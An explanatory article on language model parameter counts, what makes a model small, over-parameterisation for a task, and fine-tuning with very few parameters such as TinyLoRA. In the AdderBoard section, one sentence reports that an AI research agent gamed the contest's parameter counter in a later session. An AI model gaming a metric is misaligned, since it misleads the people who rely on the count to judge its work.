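# Why large language models are larger than a single task needs, and how small models match them

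## What parameters are and what counts as a small model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. A program generates text by picking one of the likelier tokens, adding it to the end and running the network again. The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training gradually adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the subject of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), ranged from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The largest models available for download in late 2026 have more than a trillion.

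Models of that size are built to handle any task. Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 on more than 160 languages, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). A firm that uses such a model only to sort support tickets in English still has to host the whole model. How much of the network that task needs is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires knowing where the parameters are and how much memory and computation each one uses.

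### Where the parameters sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer begins with a word table, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The list for each token passes through a stack of L layers, each of which adds to the numbers in it. A table of the same shape as the first then turns the final list into probabilities for the next token. Some models reuse the word table for this last step, while others keep a separate one.

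A layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. It multiplies each token's list of d numbers by three d-by-d matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value gets mixed in. A fourth d-by-d matrix processes the mixture, so attention takes 4d² parameters. The second part, the feed-forward part, works on each token separately. One matrix expands the list to 4d numbers, a simple nonlinear function is applied, and another matrix reduces the list to d numbers again. Those two matrices hold 8d² parameters. That makes 12d² per layer and about 12·L·d² for L layers, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The rule leaves out the word tables and some minor terms.

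*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented phi-1, a code-writing model from Microsoft with 24 layers and a width of 2048. Multiplying the width squared by 12 gives 50.3 million parameters per layer, a third of them in attention and two thirds in the feed-forward part, so the 24 layers have 1.21 billion. The published total is 1.3 billion. Word tables roughly account for the difference, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at this width adds about 0.1 billion parameters per table. The same calculation gives 174 billion for GPT-3, which has 96 layers of width 12,288 and 175 billion parameters in total.

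Newer models often have a "gated" feed-forward part with three matrices instead of the older two. If the inner width is 8d/3 instead of 4d, the three matrices still hold 8d² parameters in total, so the factor of 12 stays the same, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows.

The word tables make up a negligible share of GPT-3's parameters but a substantial share of a small model's. Gunasekar and colleagues also trained a version of phi-1 with 20 layers of width 1024. The rule gives 252 million parameters for it, but the published size is 350 million, so more than a quarter of its parameters lie outside the layers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left the tables out of their counts, while the study known as Chinchilla, a later and equally influential one on model size and training data, counted all parameters. For small models,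 this difference is large enough to distort a comparison.

The number of parameters is a reasonable summary of a network, even though depth and width can vary independently. Kaplan and colleagues found that shape matters little when that number is fixed. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1600.

### How training sets them

Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions. The error at each position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. During training, a computer runs the network on a batch of text, works backwards to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. It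 repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The loss never reaches zero because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is only a rough measure of how well a model does any one task. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting football results without getting any better at arithmetic.

Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a narrower set of examples. Gunasekar and colleagues started with a model that solved 29% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, and trained it for seven more hours on fewer than 180 million tokens of programming exercises. The fine-tuned model solved 51%.

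Reinforcement learning requires a way to score a model's answers, but no worked answers to learn from. The model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Introducing Inkling-Small*, from the American company Thinking Machines, describes doing this with forecasting questions about real events. The scoring rule gave lower rewards, on average, for exaggerated confidence, so the model's stated probabilities became better calibrated.

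### What each parameter costs

To generate a token, the model runs a forward calculation that takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also includes a backward calculation, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, so each training token takes about six operations per parameter. A whole training run therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations.

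Phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters and was initially trained on 51 billion tokens, which works out to 4 × 10²⁰ operations. The run took 770 hours of chip time on Nvidia A100s. That is about 140 trillion operations a second per chip, a little under half the A100's rated peak for 16-bit numbers, which is plausible for a well-run job.

The rule ignores the work of matching queries against keys, which uses no parameters and grows with the length of the text. By the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, for a text of n tokens and a model of width d, this work adds n/(12d) of the computation the rule counts. For phi-1, that is 8% at 2,048 tokens and about 100% at 25,000.

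The memory needed to store a model's parameters is the number of parameters times the bytes each one occupies. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Storing parameters with fewer bits is called quantization, which the chip designer Arm describes as giving up a little accuracy for a smaller and more efficient model.

Real models take up somewhat more space than the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, and uses a 4-bit format, so it should take up 1.4 terabytes. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. The excess is probably the scaling factors that accompany 4-bit numbers, plus some parts kept at higher precision. A running model also needs working memory for the text it is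 processing, mostly for a store of keys and values called the KV cache. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that, on an iPhone 17 Pro, a model with 2.6 billion parameters used 2.3 GB and models with 9 billion used 6.9 GB. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would take 1.3 GB and 4.5 GB.

### Total and active parameters

In the models described so far, every token passes through every parameter, so computation and memory both depend on the total parameter count. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so computation and memory no longer depend on the same count. A layer has several feed-forward parts, called "experts", instead of one, and a small router network picks a few of them for each token.

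*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier Mistral model, as its example. Each layer has eight experts, and the router picks two for each token. The model has 47 billion parameters in total, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. The six unused experts in each layer account for the 34 billion difference, so each expert holds about 5.7 billion parameters across all the layers. The remaining 1.7 billion or so, mainly attention and word tables, serve every token. The total is less than the 56 billion that "8x7B" suggests because these shared parameters are counted only once. Mixtral does about as much computation per token as a 13-billion-parameter model, but all 47 billion parameters have to be in memory because the next token may go to different experts.

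Kimi K3 goes much further, using only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to SemiAnalysis. That leaves 104 billion parameters active, under 4% of the total. Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needs fewer operations per token, about 208 billion compared with 350 billion.

### Where "small" begins

There is no agreed boundary between small and large language models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough to be practical for one user, and a large model as any other. As of 2025, Belcak and colleagues were comfortable counting most models below 10 billion parameters as small.

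The limit is stricter for phones. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* requires a model to fit in 8 GB after quantization, including the KV cache for about 8,000 tokens. At 4 bits per parameter, 8 GB could hold 16 billion parameters if it stored only the weights. But 9-billion-parameter models already take up 6.9 GB in practice, so the real limit is probably not far above 10 billion. The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) chose models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters for its new tests on Android devices, which is consistent with that estimate.

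Others set a fixed limit on the number of parameters. Some general reference works put it at 40 billion, as does Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, which places models of 4 billion or less in a separate "tiny" class. Artificial Analysis therefore has two working definitions, one for phones and one for sorting a catalogue. According to *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a report by the model marketplace OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z drew the line at 15 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B is thus small by Artificial Analysis' 40-billion limit but medium in the OpenRouter and a16z report. Under Belcak and colleagues' definition, whether it is small depends on the computer. At 4 bits each, its weights take 13.5 GB, which is too much for a phone but not for a well-equipped laptop.

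Belcak and colleagues' vagueness about the device is a real weakness of their definition, but a fixed parameter count goes out of date faster. They rejected one because hardware improves, and a model considered small today may later be considered large, or the reverse. The boundary can move even on the same hardware. Eight gigabytes of memory holds 4 billion parameters at 16 bits and 16 billion at 4 bits, so quantization alone can move it by a factor of four. Expectations about model size also change. The biggest model in the 2020 experiments of Kaplan and colleagues had 1.5 billion parameters, not counting word tables. A model of about that size, LFM3-1.7B, now ranks near the top of Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*.

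The device-based definition also works better for mixture-of-experts models, for which a single parameter count is ambiguous. Whether a model fits on a device depends on its total parameters, while its speed depends largely on its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. By this definition, a small language model has to fit on the device and run fast enough, which in practice still means under about 10 billion parameters in total.

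### The range in late 2026

The smallest model in Artificial Analysis's phone tests, LFM2.5-230M, has 230 million parameters. Kimi K3 was the largest open model by parameter count when it appeared in July, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). In October, Mistral published the weights of another model with at least a trillion parameters, Large 4, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Thinking Machines' two Inkling models fall between the smallest and largest sizes, as does the family described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which ranges from a few billion to 375 billion parameters. The last two columns of the table apply the cost rules to each model.

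| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations per generated token | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 0.23 billion | all | 0.5 billion | 0.1 GB |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | all | 14 billion | 3.5 GB |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | all | 54 billion | 13.5 GB |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 18 GB |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | 24 billion | 138 GB |
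| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 billion | 23 billion | 46 billion | 188 GB |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 82 billion | 488 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 208 billion | 1,400 GB |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the total number of parameters grows about 12,000-fold, while the computation per token grows about 450-fold. A larger model can also need less computation than a smaller one. K2 Horizon, with 36 billion parameters, needs more memory than Qwen3.8 27B but about a seventh of the computation.

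All of these are open models, whose weights anyone can download and count. The companies behind the leading closed models mostly don't publish their parameter counts. When Thinking Machines compared Inkling-Small with nine other models, it listed total and active parameters for all the open ones but left the entries blank for Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT 5.6 Luna. Any claim that a small model matches one of these closed models at a fraction of its size therefore relies on a guess about the closed model's size.

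## What it means for a model to be too large for a task

People use the word "over-parameterised" in at least four senses, and evidence for one of them often has no bearing on the others.

In statistics, a model is over-parameterised if it has more parameters than training examples. Whether a language model is over-parameterised depends on whether each token or each document counts as an example. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give a ratio of about one parameter to 20 training tokens for models that make the best use of their training compute. They also note that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. But small models now train on far more tokens per parameter. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked the published figures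 for 257 models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter among those with 1 to 10 billion parameters, excluding mixture-of-experts designs. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), or about 1,900 per parameter. If a document averages 2,000 tokens, Llama 3 8B had roughly one training document per parameter, which makes it a borderline case even when documents are the examples.

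Parameters that are surplus in the statistical sense aren't necessarily wasted. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) considers parameter count a poor measure of a model's complexity. A polynomial with far more terms than there are data points can still produce a straight line if the fitting procedure penalises the higher-order terms. Wilson argues that adding parameters to a neural network strengthens a similar preference for simple solutions.

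Engineers who compress models call a trained network over-parameterised if they can remove parameters without making it worse. In work on fine-tuning, the word can mean that changing very few parameters is enough to teach a model a new task. Researchers call the number needed the intrinsic dimension. The sense that matters to someone choosing a model is over-parameterisation for a task, which means having more parameters than the smallest model that could do the task equally well.

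Any one of these can be true when the other three are false. Suppose a network must reproduce 1,000 random codes of 100 digits each. Each code carries 332 bits of information, so at 16 bits per parameter the network needs at least 21,000 parameters. A network close to that limit has 21 times as many parameters as training examples, but it needs nearly all of them. Nobody could delete many of its parameters, teach it 1,000 new codes by changing only a few, or build a much smaller network for the same job.

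Conversely, a network that adds numbers may be larger than the task needs without being over-parameterised in any other sense. Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two numbers of up to ten digits with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test sums. The contest grew out of a request he gave to two AI coding tools, Claude Code, which produced a network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex, which produced one with 1,644. By April 2026, contestants had trained one with 62, so the 6,080-parameter network is about a hundred times larger than necessary. But a program can generate millions of sums to train it on, far more than it has parameters. If its calculation also uses every weight, and training had to adjust them all, it isn't over-parameterised in the other two senses either.

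Another AdderBoard entry, with 275 parameters, comes from truncating a trained network of 311. Even if 311 had been the smallest size that worked when trained from scratch, the network would still have had removable parameters. A model that can learn a task by changing 1% of its parameters may still need the other 99%. Suppose a network with no spare parameters sorts emails into "billing" and "technical", and the firm swaps the two names. The network can learn the new task by exchanging the few parameters behind the labels, but it still needs all the others to process the emails.

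### The smallest sufficient size

The smallest sufficient size for a task is the fewest parameters a model needs to reach a target accuracy on it, given a training method, training data and a number of tokens generated per answer. The task includes the mix of inputs used to measure accuracy. A model larger than the smallest sufficient size is over-parameterised for the task under those conditions.

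Nobody can calculate the smallest model size that is sufficient for a realistic task. If a model can do the task, the smallest sufficient size is no larger than that model. A failed attempt with a smaller model is much weaker evidence that the task needs a larger one, because a better method might succeed. Better methods reduced AdderBoard's record for trained models from 1,644 parameters to 62.

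The number of parameters needed depends heavily on how the weights are set. By April 2026, contestants who set the weights by hand instead of training them had reached 10 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper about an AI agent for research, reports a 5-parameter design from a run that took eight minutes and cost $1.05. In its next session, the agent gamed the parameter counter. Hand-set weights show what a network can represent, but ordinary training may not find them. These figures also depend on AdderBoard's rules, which count shared numbers once and ignore fixed codes for token positions.

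Whether a model is too large also depends on the accuracy required. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), three-layer transformers trained on a three-step reasoning task reached 11.9% accuracy at a width of 128, 72.2% at 256, and 99.6% at both 512 and 1024. A width of 256 is enough for someone who needs 70% accuracy, but not for someone who needs 99%. The network with a width of 1024 has about four times as many parameters per layer as the one with a width of 512, but is no more accurate.

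Training data and the number of attempts at each question also shift the answer. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, modelled their combined effect using 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters each:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and k the number of attempts at each question. The remaining letters on the right are fitted constants. L is a loss for the task, the average negative logarithm of the probability that at least one of the k attempts is correct. Fixing L at a target and solving for N gives the size required:

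N = [A / (L − E − B/D^β − G/k^γ)]^(1/α)

More training tokens or more attempts make the denominator larger, so N falls toward a floor of [A/(L − E)]^(1/α).

If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, eight independent attempts give it a 94% chance of at least one correct answer. Eight attempts may help less if 30% is its average over many questions. For example, if it succeeds 60% of the time on half the questions and never on the rest, eight attempts still solve only about half. Repeated attempts are also useful only if there is a way to identify the correct one.

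Extra attempts and longer answers use more tokens, so a fair comparison has to count those tokens. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) recommends measuring the computation for an answer as active parameters times generated tokens. ZAYA1-8B is a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 0.7 billion of its 8 billion parameters for each token. By this measure, it can generate about ten tokens with the computation that an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model uses for one.

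For some tasks, writing out intermediate steps doesn't reduce the size of model needed. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that, at a fixed numerical precision, a model needs a number of parameters proportional to the number of arbitrary items it must memorise, with or without intermediate steps. The proof is similar to the calculation for the random codes. There are more possible sets of answers than different small networks, so small networks can't produce them all.

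### The argument in four premises

The argument that a small specialist can replace a generalist has four premises:

1. A narrow task uses few of the generalist's skills and facts.
2. The generalist spends parameters on the rest.
3. The rest can be absent without harming the task.
4. Some practical procedure yields the smaller model.

If a small model does a task as well as a large one, for whatever reason, that is enough to prove that the large model is larger than the task needs. The other premises explain why we should expect such a small model to exist, and for which tasks.

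Measurements inside networks give some support to the idea that a narrow task uses only a small part of a model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a search for the smallest set of components that reproduces a single next-token prediction when everything else at that position is set to zero. The sets had 2 to 21 components out of tens of thousands, and two were enough in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. But each set reproduces only one prediction, and the many thousands of predictions in a task may together use much more of the network.

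*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also provides indirect evidence about what the extra parameters do. In its experiments, scores on trivia questions kept improving as the number of parameters grew, but scores on two programming tests got worse once a model had too many parameters for its training data. One would expect this if much of the added capacity stored facts, although the experiments don't locate those facts in the network.

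A model can be too small for all of language and still too large for sorting emails. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes the view that even models with billions of parameters are too small for language as a whole, so skills have to share space and interfere with each other. That interference would be a reason to prefer a specialist. Sharing is more of a problem for the third premise, because if the parameters that process an email also serve translation and programming, nobody can simply cut out the other skills, and learning them may have improved the shared parameters.

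### The case for small models in software agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* applies the argument to software agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to plan a job, use other software and carry the job out. Belcak and colleagues describe an agent as a "heavily instructed and externally choreographed gateway" to a language model. The agent's prompts limit the model to a small part of what it can do, and the agent keeps making the same few kinds of call. They argue that a small model fine-tuned for those calls would be enough.

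Fixed output formats narrow the work further. Ordinary code often has to read the model's output, and that code fails if the format is wrong. A generalist model can write the same tool instruction in JSON, XML or Python, but a given agent needs only one of these, and being able to produce the others only makes mistakes possible. Belcak and colleagues therefore prefer a small model trained on a single format.

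The strong form of the opposing view is that a large model will always outperform a small one of the same generation on any single language task. One argument for this view comes from scaling laws and experiments in which large models beat small ones, including small ones trained from scratch for the task. Another is the hypothesis that large models have a "semantic hub", a mechanism that combines meaning across languages and kinds of data, and that small models lack room for one. If so, knowledge that looks irrelevant to a task could still improve performance on it.

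Belcak and colleagues answer that scaling studies keep the architecture constant, whereas small models benefit from architectures designed for them. These studies also leave out fine-tuning, which can make a small model reliable enough for a task. Small models also cost less to run, so they can do more computation for each answer. They argue that the semantic hub would be of little use to agents, because agents break complex jobs into very simple steps.

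A model is too large for a task if a smaller model is accurate enough, even if the large model is more accurate. Fine-tuning can make a small model accurate enough without making it better than the large one, whose owner can fine-tune it too. If a firm needs 98% accuracy, and the large model reaches 99.5% and the small one 99%, the large model is more accurate but still over-parameterised for that requirement.

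The longer a job is, the more accurate a model must be at each step. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, point out that an agent succeeds only if every step does. A model that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step job 36% of the time, while one that gets 99% right completes it 82% of the time. By the same calculation, completing 80% of jobs takes 93% accuracy per step over three steps and 98.9% over 20. Dividing a job into simpler steps therefore raises the accuracy that each step needs, which weakens the reply about the semantic hub. The effect also appeared in their tests of 15 open models. On 20-step jobs, a 3-billion-parameter model needed a tenth as much energy per success as a 27-billion-parameter model, but on 100-step jobs, a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed nearly four times as much as an 8-billion-parameter model.

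Giving a small model more computation per answer isn't always more efficient than using a larger model. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) compares a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. Step-by-step reasoning made the small model more accurate, but used so much energy that the larger model offered the better trade-off between accuracy and energy.

Alexei Novikov, a reader, raised a different difficulty in a July 2025 letter to the researchers that NVIDIA published. He wrote that some people see large reasoning models as an alternative to agent workflows. If one model plans and carries out the whole job, there are no narrow calls to hand to a specialised model. Belcak answered that small models can also use reasoning within specialised tasks, but this gives them a role only where someone has already divided up the work.

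### Three tasks

Sorting support emails into eight categories fits the definition well. A firm can ask for 95% accuracy on past emails that its staff have labelled, and each answer is a single word. The model needs broad English, because customers describe the same problem in many ways, but it needs little knowledge of other languages, programming or history. *How Small Can You Go?* (2025) covers a comparable sorting task, detecting critical errors in translations between English and German. Fine-tuned models had similar scores, even though the largest, with 1.7 billion parameters, was nearly five times the size of the smallest, with 0.35 billion.

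A model that translates between English and German doesn't have to write programs or handle the other 158 or more languages that Mistral Large 4 covers, but the text may be about any subject. To translate "bat" into German, the model has to distinguish an animal from a piece of sports equipment, and a contract or a medical report requires specialised vocabulary. The smallest sufficient size will probably be much lower for weather bulletins than for novels. It also depends on how the firm measures accuracy, since most sentences have several good translations. Training on other languages may improve translation between these two, so it is less certain here that the model can do without them.

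Answering any question a customer may ask is a broad task, though it sounds like a single job. A customer of an electronics shop might ask about a warranty, the consumer law behind it, the physics of batteries or a program that won't run, in any language. Answering all of these takes most of what a generalist can do, so the first premise fails and there is little that a smaller model could leave out. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, favour small models for most agent work, but consider large ones better for questions that depend heavily on knowledge and that looking up documents can't resolve.

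Acting on a customer's request can demand still more reliability. Siraj and Barbati compare six hypothetical models. For a three-step triage task, the least reliable model, which gets 93% of steps right, is the most efficient choice. For a 40-step customer-service job, it uses almost three times as much energy per success as a model that gets 97% right. If the job includes an irreversible payment and the firm wants a 95% chance of success within two attempts, only the most reliable model, which gets 99.5% of steps right, qualifies.

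The firm can narrow the customer-service task by having the model answer only from a product manual that the software supplies, and pass everything else to a person or a larger model. The model then no longer needs to store the facts, but it does need to find the answer in a passage and recognise when the answer isn't there. When it fails to recognise this, it wrongly tries to answer the question itself.

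## How few parameters must change to learn a task

People who study fine-tuning sometimes call a trained model over-parameterised because it can learn a new task by training very few numbers. In the best-known recent case, from February 2026, training 13 numbers was enough to adapt a model with 7.6 billion parameters. This isn't strong evidence that most of the 7.6 billion are surplus.

### Intrinsic dimension

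Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all D parameters of a model. To find out how much of that freedom a task needs, researchers freeze the model and train a much shorter list of d new numbers, which a fixed random matrix spreads over all the parameters:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained parameters, z is a list of d trainable numbers that start at zero, and P is the random matrix, with D rows and d columns. Changing one number in z changes every parameter in the model, in proportions that P fixes in advance. The intrinsic dimension of a task, for a given model, is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the target is 76.5%.

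Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the measure, which dates from 2018, to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million parameters, storing the matrix P for 1,000 trainable numbers would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random transform that doesn't require storing the matrix. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 trainable numbers on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 on a similar test with pairs of questions. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on the question test. These are upper limits, because well-chosen directions might require fewer numbers than random ones.

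The threshold of 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy is lenient. About two thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "yes" gets about 67%. If full fine-tuning reaches 90%, the threshold is 81%, which is only about 60% of the way from 67% to 90%.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimensions of six tasks as pretraining progressed. These dimensions kept falling, even though the pretraining didn't include the tasks' training data. As the model got better at predicting text in general, it needed less adjustment to learn each task.

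### From LoRA to a handful of numbers

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to fine-tune a model without training all of it. It leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + AB

If W is a d × k matrix, then A is d × r and B is r × k, where the rank r is usually small. At rank 1, B measures how far the input list of numbers points in one direction, and A adds a fixed list to the output, scaled by that measurement. Training has to find both the direction and the fixed list.

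A rank-r update to a d × k matrix takes r(d + k) numbers. A layer of phi-1 has four attention matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 and two feed-forward matrices of 2,048 by 8,192. At rank 1, the update takes 4,096 numbers for each attention matrix and 10,240 for each feed-forward matrix. The total is 36,864, or 0.07% of the layer's 50.3 million parameters.

LoRA can't go below rank 1, which for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still means training about 3 million parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes TinyLoRA, a method that goes below this minimum.

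They started from LoRA-XS, an earlier method that takes its directions from W instead of learning them. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, breaks W down into pairs of input and output directions and ranks the pairs by how strongly W connects them. LoRA-XS keeps the top r pairs fixed and trains only a small r-by-r matrix R that recombines them:

W' = W + UΣRVᵀ

U and V hold the output and input directions, and Σ holds their strengths. The number of trainable values is now r² per weight matrix, regardless of the model's width. Morris and colleagues set r = 2, which gives four trainable values per weight matrix.

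TinyLoRA then replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices:

R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

Only the u weights are trainable. If u is 1, training can only change the strength of a single random pattern in each matrix.

Finally, several matrices can share the same trained weights. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in total. Adapting the model takes 196 trained numbers if each matrix has its own, 13 if groups of up to 16 matrices share one, and only one if all the matrices share it.

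Training sets 13 independent numbers, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. Together they change billions of weights across all 196 matrices, which hold most of the model's parameters.

### Thirteen numbers and two baselines

Morris and colleagues tested TinyLoRA on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers to each of 7,500 training problems and received a reward for each correct final answer. Reported accuracy rose from 76% to about 80% with one trained number, 91% with 13, and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

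Morris and colleagues also trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested the result on six problem sets, up to competition level. Here they give the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, not 76%, and don't explain where the 76% comes from. They took the results for no training and full training from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where those figures belong to the base model, which had not gone through Alibaba's instruction training. The comparison therefore mixes results from two different models.

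*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) measured the untrained Instruct model directly. The table compares that result, in the second row, with the published ones, all as percentages.

| Qwen2.5-7B version | Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 3.3 | 30.1 | 25.7 | 40.3 |
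| Instruct | 0 | 91.7 | 75.4 | 50.0 | 13.3 | 36.8 | 41.2 | 51.4 |
| Instruct | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 16.0 | 36.3 | 27.1 | 50.1 |
| Instruct | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 38.8 | 37.1 | 53.2 |
| Base | 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 40.4 | 38.6 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters appears to give two thirds of the gain from full training when measured from the base model, but none of it when measured from the untrained Instruct model. The true share could be somewhere in between, because the two groups used different test set-ups. The large gap on Minerva shows how much the set-up can affect scores. AIME also has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

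Kulkarni and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 1 to 16 parameters of the Instruct model, which raised its GSM8K score by at most 0.4 points. They trained on MATH problems instead of GSM8K, so this isn't an exact repeat. But if the untrained model can score over 90%, the rise from 76% to 91% probably came more from how the first test was run than from any new skill. For example, a checker that requires an exact match can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

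### What the small updates change

The method does work on some models. Morris and colleagues compared the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, before and after training. Its average score on the six tests rose from 37.2% to 43.7% when they trained 196 parameters, to 52.8% with 392, and to 59.5% with full training.

Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B suggest that such an update mostly makes the model more reliable at giving good answers it could already produce. They scored the model on MATH-500 both by always taking the most likely next token and by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Before training, it got 64.0% with the most likely tokens and 43.5% with random draws. Training 256 numbers raised the score with random draws to 60.4%, but added only 3.1 points when the model always took the most likely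 token. A LoRA adapter with 81 million numbers raised the score with random draws to 72.0%, well above both of the untrained model's scores.

In another experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model's score on GSM8K from 41.5% to 68.8% by setting only two numbers. Part of the improvement came from stopping a repetition loop that had spoiled many of the model's answers. With so few numbers to set, they didn't need the usual training procedure. They tried different values, fitted a statistical model to the scores and used it to choose which values to try next.

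Other model families gain less from training so few parameters. Reinforcement learning with up to four trained numbers changed the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B by no more than 1.9 points on GSM8K and MATH-500. Morris and colleagues found that Llama needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen for the same performance. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, its results are a poor guide to tasks absent from that data. Zeng and colleagues note that Qwen2.5 also differs in having a lot of synthetic data in its pretraining, and that its base models already follow instructions and check their own work.

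Methods other than TinyLoRA have also worked with small updates. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes earlier work that matched full training by training one list of numbers per layer, which is added to the layer's output. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is far more than TinyLoRA's 13 but still a tiny fraction of a model.

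### Why reinforcement learning needs so few

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by counting bits. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to learn to predict every token of a worked solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. A 150-token solution with half a bit of unpredictable information per token would carry 75 bits. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is the reward. Four answers marked right or wrong carry at most four bits, and accidental differences in wording tend to cancel out over many attempts. An update with little capacity can therefore store the information from the rewards but not the information in the worked solutions.

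The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis in isolation, because the supervised runs used solutions from the dataset, while the reinforcement learning runs used the model's own answers. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own answers might behave differently.

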